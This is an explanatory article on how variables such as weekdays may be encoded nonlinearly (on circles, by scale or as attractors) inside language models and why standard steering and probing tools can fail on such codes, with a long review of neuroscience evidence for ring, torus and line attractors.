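# Intervening on nonlinearly encoded variables inside language models

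## How a variable can be stored in a model's activations, and how it is changed

Language models are neural networks that predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how they do this, including which quantities a network computes between its input and output and what form those quantities take inside it. Researchers call such a quantity a variable. For example, a variable might be the weekday that the answer to a question depends on, or the mood of a film review. To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers change the variable's value inside the network as it runs and check whether the output changes to match. Engineers use the same kind of intervention, called steering, to change a model's behaviour without retraining it.

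Any intervention on a variable depends on an assumption about how the model stores it. The usual assumption is that each variable has its own direction, so that moving the activations along it changes that variable and little else. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing steering methods largely rely on this assumption. For some variables it is wrong, and an intervention based on it can then put the model into a state that doesn't correspond to any value of the variable.

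### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and the directions and curves discussed in this field lie in that space.

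The layers do not replace the vector at each position; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After $L$ layers it is

$$h_L = h_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_L,$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself and $o_l$ is the output of layer $l$. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map (leaving aside a normalisation step) and adds its output back through another. The stream does no computing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

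This design explains much of the appeal of directions. Layers already communicate by adding vectors to the stream, so a researcher who adds another is using the same mechanism. The stream's individual coordinates are not special. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to look for a variable in a single coordinate, and more reason to look along a direction or in a flat subspace spanned by several directions.

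### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks represent features linearly predates transformers. In early word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defined a representation as linear if its features, meaning the properties of the input that the network represents, correspond to directions in activation space. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" then spread quickly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

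A compact formal version appears in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026):

$$f(x) = A\,z(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for the input $x$, the columns of the matrix $A$ are the feature directions, and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is present. These strengths are never negative, and only a few are nonzero for any given input. The matrix may have more columns than the activation has dimensions, because a network can fit in extra features by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, provided that few of them are active together. This is called superposition. The activation is a linear function of the features, but the features can be very complicated functions of the text.

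Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), observed that the 2022 definition had run two claims together. One is that features are one-dimensional, so that each has a single direction and a single number for its strength. The other is that activations are sums: when two features are present, their contributions add, and a stronger feature makes the same contribution scaled up. A paper on circular features had prompted the clarification, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and its notation shows the difference well:

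$$h = \sum_i v_i f_i \qquad \text{against} \qquad h = \sum_i V_i \mathbf{f}_i.$$

On the left, each $f_i$ is a number that multiplies one direction $v_i$. On the right, each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a vector with few entries, which the matrix $V_i$ maps into a low-dimensional linear subspace of the activation space. Both versions are sums, but only the left one requires features to be one-dimensional.

A two-dimensional feature is of interest only if it is more than a pair of ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but a point that can lie anywhere on the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ does not, because one coordinate determines the other up to its sign however the axes are rotated.

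According to the Anthropic note, the claim that matters is that features add together. If some features are multidimensional, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if features do not add together, "it's back to the drawing board". This seems right for reading a variable but is too optimistic for changing one. Adding a fixed vector can change a one-dimensional feature correctly from any starting point, but no fixed vector can do this for a feature encoded on a circle.

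The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is encoded linearly, which a single counterexample refutes, while the weak form is that some features are, which is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

### Four kinds of code

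In the simplest case, a variable is stored along a single direction. The activation is $h = c + z\,v$, where $v$ is a fixed vector, the number $z$ represents the variable's value, and $c$ is everything else in the activation at that position. Equal changes in the value move the activation by equal amounts along $v$, whatever the starting value.

A curved code replaces the line with a curve inside a small flat subspace:

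$$h = c + V g(z),$$

where the point $g(z)$ travels along the curve as $z$ changes. For a circle $g(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Researchers have found weekdays arranged in roughly this way in real language models. For a number $n$ and a period $T$, the pair $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ is a Fourier feature, and a Fourier feature together with a straight axis along which $n$ grows makes a helix.

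The word "nonlinear" has caused confusion, which Engels and colleagues address in a footnote. A circle is linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. In addition, ordinary inputs put the activation on the circle, leaving most of the plane empty, and the relation between value and position is curved. The circle can still satisfy the requirement that features add. Each of its points defines a ray from the centre, distance along the ray gives the feature's strength, and moving around the centre changes its meaning.

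In a magnitude code the scale of a vector carries information that a linear code would put into its direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe one in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. The task is to memorise a sequence and repeat it. Each token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its position in the sequence sets the scale:

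$$h = s_1 e(i_1) + s_2 e(i_2) + s_3 e(i_3) + \dots$$

with scales $s_j$ that shrink quickly. The network outputs the token with the largest scale, subtracts it, and can then output the next, which is why Csordás and his co-authors speak of onion representations.

In a toy version, let token a be $(1, 0)$ and token b be $(0, 1)$, and let the scales for the three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a gives $(1.01, 0.10)$. Adding the difference between the tokens at the middle scale, $0.1 \times (1, -1)$, turns the middle token into an a and gives $(1.11, 0)$, the state for a, a, a. Adding the same difference at full scale gives $(2.01, -0.90)$, which no sequence produces. A threshold on the first coordinate identifies the first token, but no threshold identifies the middle one, because the first coordinate is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when the middle token is an a, and 0, 0.01,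 1.00 or 1.01 when it is a b. The second coordinate is always 1.11 minus the first, so it gives no further information. This code is nonlinear in a different sense from the circle. The contributions add up, but scaling one up tenfold moves the token to an earlier position instead of making it more strongly present.

Attractor dynamics describe what happens to a state after the network has produced it. In a system that updates its state by a rule $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$, a state $h^*$ is fixed if $F(h^*) = h^*$, and it is an attractor if the rule also returns nearby states to it. A continuous attractor is a connected set of fixed states, such as a ring, that attracts nearby states to the set. The update rule reverses a push off the ring over the following steps but preserves a push along it. Neuroscientists have found evidence of ring attractors in animal brains.

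The nonlinearity in an attractor code is in the rule $F$. A linear rule can also hold a value, but the states it leaves unchanged always form a flat set, such as a line or a plane. A ring of stable states, or several separate ones, therefore requires a nonlinear rule. A ring attractor and a plain circular code can look identical in recordings of ordinary activity, but they can respond differently to an intervention, because a network with a ring attractor may undo part of the change.

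### The standard tools, and what each assumes

A *linear probe* reads a variable. The researcher collects activations for inputs whose value is known and fits a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

predicts the value. For a category such as the weekday, $\hat{y}$ holds one score per category and the highest score wins. The probe assumes that a linear function of the activation is enough to recover the value in the form the researcher has chosen for it. It can read the position of a point on a circle if the target is the sine and cosine of the angle, and it fails on the same circle if the target is the angle in degrees, which jumps from 360 back to 0.

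A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it, and Lee and colleagues treat these as separate claims. A probe also doesn't show how to change the variable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it out. Suppose "cat" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has $(0.6, 0.8)$. The probe that responds to "cat" but not to "happy" is $(1, -0.75)$. Adding this probe vector to the activation would raise the reading for "cat" but also unintentionally lower the reading for "happy" by 0.94.

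A *steering vector* changes a variable. In the common recipe, contrastive activation addition, the researcher writes $N$ pairs of prompts, one of each pair with the wanted property ($x_i^+$) and one without it ($x_i^-$), and averages the differences between their activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) both use this form. The latter also adds random vectors of the same length as a control, to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of adding any vector of that length. A variant moves the activation along the straight line between two known points $h_0$ and $h_1$, through $(1-t)h_0 + t h_1$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Adding the same vector everywhere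 assumes that it has the same effect wherever the activation starts, and following a straight line assumes that the points between two meaningful activations are also meaningful. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes both as assuming a flat, Euclidean geometry.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first (the source) and saves its activations, then runs the second (the destination) and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one:

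$$h_{\text{dest}} \leftarrow h_{\text{source}}.$$

If patching an activation makes the model lean towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. Patching a whole activation assumes nothing about the shape of the encoding, because the model itself computed the inserted vector. However, the patch replaces everything stored in that activation, not only the variable of interest, and it can only insert values for which the researcher has a prompt.

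*Distributed alignment search* narrows the patch to a subspace and finds the subspace by training. The method comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It starts from a hypothesised algorithm with named variables, such as "take the weekday, take the number of days to add, and count forward". For a base input and a source input, the method multiplies both activations by a rotation matrix $R$, copies $k$ of the rotated coordinates from source to base, and rotates back:

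$$h' = R^{\top}\left[(I - \Pi) R\,h_{\text{base}} + \Pi R\,h_{\text{source}}\right].$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. With the model frozen, gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the model's answer after the swap matches the answer the algorithm would give if its variable took the source's value. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce this answer. The researcher must choose $k$ in advance, as *RAVEL* (2024) makes explicit.

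Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation is necessary with a small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when they add up to more than 1.8. With $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 1)$ as the source, replacing the base's first input with the source's should give $(1, 1)$, and hence "true". Copying the first hidden number directly from source to base gives a sum of $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network outputs "false". Rotating both hidden pairs back by 20 degrees, copying the first coordinate from source to base, and rotating the result forward again gives $0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88$, so the network outputs "true".

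The method assumes that some rotation of the activation lets its coordinates be split into blocks, one for each variable and one for everything else. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) states the assumption in this form. The method assumes nothing about how points are arranged inside a block, so it can handle a variable encoded on a circle as long as the block has two dimensions. It has trouble with the onion code because the variables share one subspace and differ only in scale.

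A *sparse autoencoder* needs no hypothesis about the variable. It is a second, small network that rebuilds activations from a large learned dictionary, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to pull a large number of interpretable features out of a one-layer transformer. In the notation of Engels and colleagues, training looks for matrices $E$ and $D$ that minimise

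$$\left\lVert h - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(E h)\right\rVert^2 + \lambda \left\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(E h)\right\rVert_0$$

over many activations. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, and the second counts the active items, though in practice a smoother penalty takes its place. The columns of $D$ are the atoms of the dictionary. To intervene, a researcher raises or lowers the coefficient of one atom, which moves the activation along that atom's direction. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) names the two assumptions behind the design, linear representation and superposition. Of the five tools this one leans hardest on the hypothesis, since it takes over the sum and also gives every atom exactly one direction.

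### Seven weekdays on a circle

An idealised example shows where these assumptions hold and where they fail. The seven weekdays lie in order on a circle of radius 1, evenly spaced, so neighbours are $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees apart.

| Day | Angle | Position | Vector to the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.0° | (1.000, 0.000) | (−0.377, 0.782) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.623, 0.782) | (−0.846, 0.193) |
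| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.223, 0.975) | (−0.678, −0.541) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.901, 0.434) | (0.000, −0.868) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.901, −0.434) | (0.678, −0.541) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.223, −0.975) | (0.846, 0.193) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.623, −0.782) | (0.377, 0.782) |

A linear probe can identify the day. If it has one weight vector per day, equal to that day's position, each score is the cosine of the angle between the activation and that day's position. For an activation at Thursday, the scores are 1.00 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and negative for the other four days.

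A straight line from Monday to Thursday ends at the correct point, but its midpoint is $(0.049, 0.217)$, only 0.22 from the centre, whereas a genuine weekday has radius 1. The midpoint's angle of 77.1 degrees is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the probe gives both days the same low score, 0.20. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two days are further apart. Its radius is 0.90 for neighbouring days and 0.62 for days two apart.

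Adding a fixed vector goes wrong in another way, because the vector that moves Monday to Tuesday does not move Thursday to Friday. Adding it to Thursday gives $(-1.278, 1.216)$, which has a radius of 1.76 and an angle of 136.4 degrees. Thursday is at 154.3 degrees and Friday at 205.7, so the activation has moved outwards and back towards Wednesday. If the circle were a ring attractor that restored the radius and left the angle unchanged, the lasting effect would be a step of 18 degrees in the wrong direction.

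Averaging the next-day vectors over all seven days works worse than using a single pair of days. Each vector starts where the previous one ended, so together they go once around the circle and sum to zero. Given one pair of prompts for each day, the difference-of-means recipe therefore returns a steering vector of length zero, which has no effect at any $\alpha$. The vector from Thursday to Friday does work at Thursday, but using it requires knowing beforehand that the activation is at Thursday.

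Distributed alignment search succeeds with $k = 2$ because it copies the source day's whole position. With $k = 1$ it can fail. For example, copying only Thursday's horizontal coordinate into Monday gives $(-0.901, 0)$, which is halfway between Thursday and Friday. Raising the coefficient of a sparse autoencoder's Thursday atom moves the activation straight out from the centre, which strengthens the representation of Thursday but never changes it to Friday.

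The operation that means "one day later" from every starting point is a rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 51.4^\circ & -\sin 51.4^\circ \\ \sin 51.4^\circ & \cos 51.4^\circ \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix takes Thursday, at $(-0.901, 0.434)$, to Friday, at $(-0.901, -0.434)$, and Sunday to Monday. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) uses the same matrix on pairs of oscillating features in a network that simulates fluid flow. Its reason, which also applies to weekdays, is that adding to, scaling or clamping each feature separately cannot preserve the relation between the two that makes up the oscillation.

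A rotation is a linear map, but it differs from a steering vector in that the displacement depends on where the activation already is. It is equivalent to converting $(x, y)$ into a radius and an angle, adding 51.4 degrees to the angle, and converting back. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build their general theory of interventions on this pattern. An invertible function converts the activations into new variables, the experimenter sets one of them, and the inverse function converts the result back into activations. The invertible function is called an alignment map, and it does not have to be linear.

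Where the curve has no convenient formula, Wurgaft and colleagues fit one to the activations and interpolate along it. If $s(u)$ is the point on the fitted curve with coordinate $u$, their path is $s((1-t)u_0 + t u_1)$, where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the coordinates of the endpoints. On the weekday circle, the halfway point from Monday to Thursday is at 77.1 degrees, the same angle as the midpoint of the straight line, but its radius is 1 and the midpoint's is 0.22.

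## How neuroscientists identify rings, tori and attractors from recordings

Neuroscientists studied curved codes long before anyone fitted a curve to a language model's activations. Many animals keep track of which way they are facing, and heading is a circular variable, like the weekday. Electrode arrays and microscopes can now record many neurons at once, producing vectors much like a model's activations. Researchers have to work out from these vectors what shape the activity lies on, and then whether the circuit itself holds the activity there.

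### From tuning curves to a loop

A tuning curve gives a neuron's average firing rate at each value of some variable. Head-direction cells, for example, fire most when the animal faces one particular way. Suppose neuron $i$ prefers the heading $\theta_i$ and all the neurons have tuning curves of the same shape $f$. The population's activity at heading $\theta$ is then a vector with the entries

$$r_i(\theta) = f(\theta - \theta_i).$$

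As the animal turns through a full circle, this vector traces a closed loop in a space with one dimension per neuron.

The loop is a flat circle only if $f$ is a cosine plus a constant and the preferred headings are evenly spaced. A narrower tuning curve is a sum of cosines with progressively shorter periods. Each shorter-period cosine adds a circle in its own plane, which the activity goes round two, three or more times per turn of the head, so the loop bends through many dimensions. Principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most, can miss such a ring. Nonlinear methods such as Isomap and UMAP, which are designed to keep neighbouring points together when they flatten the data, often reveal it.

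A plot of neural activity that looks like a ring does not establish that the activity has a ring structure. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, recommend topological methods for identifying rings and tori, especially those with too many dimensions to plot.

### Counting holes with persistent homology

Persistent homology identifies a shape by its holes. The researcher puts a ball around every data point, grows all the balls at the same rate, and records the radii at which each hole in their union appears and fills in.

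Suppose twelve points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a ball grows around each point. Neighbouring points are 0.52 apart, so the balls stay separate until their radius reaches 0.26, when they join into one piece that surrounds a hole. The hole lasts until the balls meet at the centre, at radius 1. A chart of these lifetimes, called a barcode, shows the hole as one long bar from 0.26 to 1. Noise in real data adds many short bars, and the long ones are the evidence for a shape.

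The Betti number $b_0$ is the number of separate pieces, $b_1$ the number of independent loops and $b_2$ the number of enclosed cavities.

| Shape | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Figure of eight | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A torus is the surface of a doughnut. One loop runs the long way around the doughnut, and another runs around the tube. Neither loop can be shrunk to a point or slid onto the other without leaving the surface. The surface encloses one cavity, the inside of the tube. A figure of eight also has two loops but no cavity, so $b_2$ is needed to distinguish it from a torus.

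Even all three numbers together are not enough to identify a torus, because a hollow sphere with two hoops attached has the same three. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* lists the extra conditions under which homology determines the shape: the data must come from a surface that is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable, meaning it has two distinct sides. The method is also sensitive to outliers, since a few stray points in the middle of a ring can fill the hole early.

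Once the topology is known, the researcher fits a curve $s(u)$ of that topology through the cloud, with $u$ measuring distance along it, and decodes each new state $r(t)$ by finding the nearest point on the curve:

$$\hat{u}(t) = \arg\min_u \lVert r(t) - s(u) \rVert.$$

None of this uses the animal's measured heading, so comparing $\hat{u}$ with the heading afterwards is a real test. The researcher may choose only the starting point of $\hat{u}$ and the direction in which it increases.

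### How a network could hold a ring of states

The theory of the ring attractor is older than the recordings that support it. In the standard model, each neuron's firing rate decays unless input keeps it up:

$$\tau \frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \Big[\sum_j W(\theta_i - \theta_j)\, r_j + b\Big]_+.$$

Here $\tau$ is the neuron's time constant, $b$ is a constant drive that is the same for every neuron, and the bracket sets negative values to zero. The weights $W$ are positive between neurons with similar preferred headings and negative between the rest, so neurons that fire together excite each other and inhibit the others, and the activity settles into a single bump. Because $W$ depends only on the difference between two neurons' preferred headings, a bump that is stable at one heading is equally stable at any other. These possible bumps form the ring. The neurons don't need to be arranged in a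 physical circle, since only their connections matter.

A compass must also move its bump when the animal turns. Khona and Fiete describe the usual solution, which they call copy-and-offset. The circuit contains two copies of the ring, with connections shifted slightly clockwise in one and slightly anticlockwise in the other. When both copies receive equal drive, their effects on the bump cancel. A turning signal excites one copy more than the other and moves the bump for as long as the signal lasts, so the bump's position reflects the sum of all the turns so far.

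The fruit fly has a compass that looks much like this diagram. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman imaged neurons whose branches fill the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped brain structure that they divided into 16 wedges. Each fly walked on a floating ball with its head fixed, and its turns rotated a scene on the surrounding screen. In 15 flies, a single bump of activity about 82 degrees wide followed a bright stripe around the ring. The bump could have been an image of the stripe, so Seelig and Jayaraman showed nine flies a scene with many features. They again saw a single bump, hardly any wider.

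In complete darkness, the bump followed the turns of 11 flies, though errors built up. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump stayed in place or reappeared there at the fly's next step, sometimes after more than 30 seconds, about a hundred times longer than the slow decay of the fluorescent sensor could explain. Seelig and Jayaraman called the results only "suggestive of" a ring attractor, because single cells might sustain their own activity without the network. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* later described a separate population of neurons that carries the turning signal and moves the bump.

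### The tests for a continuous attractor

Khona and Fiete collect four predictions that an attractor circuit should meet:

1. The population's states lie on or near a low-dimensional set.
2. After a disturbance, the state returns quickly to that set.
3. The set stays the same over time, across behavioural states, and when input that favours particular states disappears.
4. In a circuit that adds up movements, equal changes in the variable correspond to equal distances along the set. Otherwise the same turn of the head would move the estimate by different amounts at different headings.

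They treat the third, invariance, as the defining one. Sleep tests it well because the brain then receives almost no information about where the head is pointing.

Head-direction cells in the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus of mice do well on all four. The recordings come from seven mice, with 9 to 50 neurons in the sessions that allowed good decoding. While the mice foraged, the activity formed one ring with no sign of further structure, although their behaviour varied in at least five dimensions. Distance along the ring closely matched the measured heading. In REM sleep the activity fell on the same ring and tended to return to it after straying, while the decoded heading wandered like a random walk. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* found the same topology with a different analysis, with one component and one hole in both waking and REM sleep.

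However, the invariance does not fully extend to non-REM sleep, where nothing holds the ring's radius fixed. The ring grows and shrinks as the overall firing rate rises and falls, so the states fill out a cone. The angle still represents a heading.

The ring attractor model also suggests where the head-direction system should fail. Before rat pups open their eyes, their head-direction cells give unstable readings. Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, traced this instability to a turning signal too weak to move the bump of activity as far as the head turns.

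### Grid cells on a torus

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a triangular lattice. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module have the same lattice shifted by different amounts. A module's activity therefore repeats whenever the animal moves one lattice period in either of two directions. Two periodic coordinates make a torus, so the module's activity should lie on a torus even though the floor of the room is flat.

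Testing this took far more cells than testing for the ring did. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 units in three rats and identified six modules, each with 66 to 189 grid cells. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and computed its barcode. All six barcodes had the four long bars of a torus, one for its single connected piece, two for its loops and one for its cavity. Each bar was longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

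Gardner and colleagues then put the rats on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorts the lattice. The torus remained, and each cell kept roughly the same place on it, moving by 31.5 degrees on average between the two environments, compared with 135.8 degrees in shuffled data. During sleep, the torus appeared in only five of the six modules in REM and four in slow-wave sleep. In slow-wave sleep, it reappeared in one of the two missing modules when the analysis used only the cells that fire in bursts, and the other module may have had too few cells.

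The brain could not have copied the torus from the room, because a flat floor isn't a torus. The torus doesn't depend on movement in two dimensions either, since *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel. A purely feedforward circuit can also generate a torus, but Gardner and colleagues favour an attractor because the torus persists when the place cells of the hippocampus, a likely source of feedforward input, change their relations to one another. They do not rule out feedforward mechanisms that work alongside the attractor.

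Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, find that neural oscillations play a key part in making the torus visible. Whether the torus appears in a barcode therefore depends on the rhythm of the cells' firing as well as on where in the room they fire.

### A line inferred from a fitted model

A line has no holes to count, unlike a ring or a torus, so the evidence for a line attractor has to come from how the activity moves. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked for one in calcium recordings from a part of the hypothalamus that controls aggression, using six male mice, each of which met an intruder. Few of the neurons there respond specifically to attack, so the single-cell tuning curves explained little.

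Nair and colleagues fitted a model that compresses the activity to seven or eight dimensions and switches between three or four linear rules of the form

$$z_{t+1} = A_k z_t + b_k + \text{input}.$$

An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A_k$ gives the share of activity that remains along one dimension after a time step $\Delta t$, so the activity decays with a time constant of $-\Delta t / \ln|\lambda|$. With steps of 0.1 seconds, an eigenvalue of 0.95 gives a time constant of about two seconds, and 0.999 gives about 100 seconds. In the fitted models, one dimension stood out for its estimated time constant of more than 100 seconds. Activity along this dimension was low when the mouse sniffed the intruder, higher when it mounted the intruder and highest when it attacked. Across 14 animals, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking ($r^2 = 0.77$).

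Nair and colleagues measured how line-like the dynamics were by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. All six mice scored above zero, but this is weak evidence because the ratio is never below one, so the score can't be negative. The comparison with the medial preoptic area, another region of the hypothalamus, is more persuasive because the same analysis gave scores near zero there.

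When the experimenters replaced one intruder with another, the activity jumped away from the line and then returned to nearly the same point on it. This natural disturbance was uncontrolled, however, and the new intruder also supplied fresh sensory input. Nair and colleagues write that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons directly. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues later did this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024).

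### What recordings cannot settle

Consider a circuit with no connections between its neurons, each of which simply follows an outside signal about heading:

$$\tau \frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + f(\theta(t) - \theta_i).$$

The circuit's states lie on a ring, and distance along the ring can match heading perfectly. If an experimenter pushes the activity off the ring, the input restores it. The circuit passes three of the four tests without being an attractor. Unlike an attractor, it loses the heading when the input stops, and the effect of a push along the ring does not last.

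Khona and Fiete discuss real circuits where this worry applies. Activity in monkey motor cortex follows low-dimensional trajectories during reaching, but the animals were making stereotyped movements, and perturbation experiments suggest that input from the thalamus drives the pattern. Place cell activity lies on a low-dimensional surface within any one environment, but the relations between pairs of cells change between environments.

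Sleep removes signals from the outside world but not from other parts of the brain, so the thalamic ring could be a copy of an attractor elsewhere. Khona and Fiete accept this and treat where an attractor is located as a separate question from whether it exists. If pushing the activity in a region had a lasting effect, that would show that the region generates the attractor or lies upstream of it.

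Newer methods for fitting dynamics do not remove the ambiguity. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) fits a separate linear rule for each value of a measured variable. In waking recordings from the mouse head-direction circuit, this method finds a ring of fixed points, one for each heading. But the model receives the measured heading as an input, so the circuit without connections described above would yield the same ring. Conflicts between inputs are more informative. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a 2026 review, notes that when visual cues disagree with the fly's own movements, the bump may follow partly, jump or become unstable, which a simple linear filter of the inputs would not do.

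### Exact continuous attractors are fragile

There is also a theoretical objection to continuous attractors in the brain, because they need every state on the ring or line to be exactly stationary, and almost any change to the connections destroys this. Real synapses change all the time, and according to Khona and Fiete, it is still unknown how the brain would keep its weights tuned.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two neurons that inhibit each other. While both are active,

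$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 - w x_2 + 1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 - w x_1 + 1.$$

If $w = 1$, both rates of change equal $1 - x_1 - x_2$, so every point on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ is stationary and the network can store any value along it. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference $x_1 - x_2$ changes at the rate $(w - 1)(x_1 - x_2)$, so an error of one per cent in $w$ is enough to destroy this continuum of memories. At $w = 0.99$, every stored value decays towards the middle of the line, leaving one memory. At $w = 1.01$, every value except the exact middle drifts to one of the two ends, leaving two.

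But the drift is very slow. In this example it has a time constant of 100, while a push away from the line decays with a time constant of about 0.5. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem of Fenichel's to show that this holds generally. If a continuous attractor is bounded and pulls in nearby states strongly enough, a small enough change to the dynamics leaves an attracting set close to the original, with the same topology, along which the state moves slowly. They call this set a slow manifold. If $v$ is the greatest speed along it, the average error in a stored value after time $t$ is at most $vt$. Conversely, a change to the dynamics no larger than $v$ would turn the slow manifold back into an exact attractor.

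A ring has only two possible outcomes: stable and unstable points alternate around it, or the state circulates endlessly. When Ságodi and colleagues randomly perturbed a six-neuron model of the fly compass, they found between 2 and 12 fixed points, but the ring always persisted. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same theorem to a network trained to make decisions. The network's apparent line attractor is actually two stable points and an unstable one, with slow paths between them, as in the two-neuron example at $w = 1.01$.

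This means the continuous attractor can still describe memory over seconds, but it also limits what we can learn from a recording. In one of the mice, the decoded heading wandered by about 60 degrees within one second during REM sleep. That much noise would make a slow drift towards a dozen shallow resting points very hard to detect, so the even spread of headings in the data fits an exact ring and an approximate one about equally well.

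Researchers can examine the dynamics of trained networks directly. Ságodi and colleagues trained recurrent networks of several designs, with 64 to 256 hidden units, to remember an angle or keep track of turns. Every solution contained a slow manifold with the topology of a ring, usually with a few fixed points on it. They added noise to the hidden states during training, which favours solutions that pull stray states back, so networks trained without noise might not develop the same attraction. Networks that tracked turns equally well over the 256 steps used in training could differ greatly over longer periods, because those with fewer fixed points eventually lost more of the angle.

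## Curved structures recorded in language models, and why text produces them

Recording from a language model is much easier than recording from a mouse. Researchers can read every number in an activation exactly, and they can run the same sentence seven times, changing only the weekday. With such methods they have found circles, open curves and curved surfaces in several families of models. They also have a good theory of where many of these shapes come from, which makes the shapes weaker evidence about a model's computations than they first seemed.

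### Circles, open curves and a colour surface

Engels and colleagues found ordered arrangements of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, and of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. They grouped the atoms of a sparse autoencoder by similarity and looked for groups whose activations formed an irreducible shape, without choosing the variables in advance.

The calendar order is itself some evidence that the match is not due to chance. There are 360 ways to order seven days around a ring, ignoring starting point and direction, and about 20 million ways to order twelve months. Searching through many groups of atoms makes a chance match more likely for the weekdays but hardly matters for the months.

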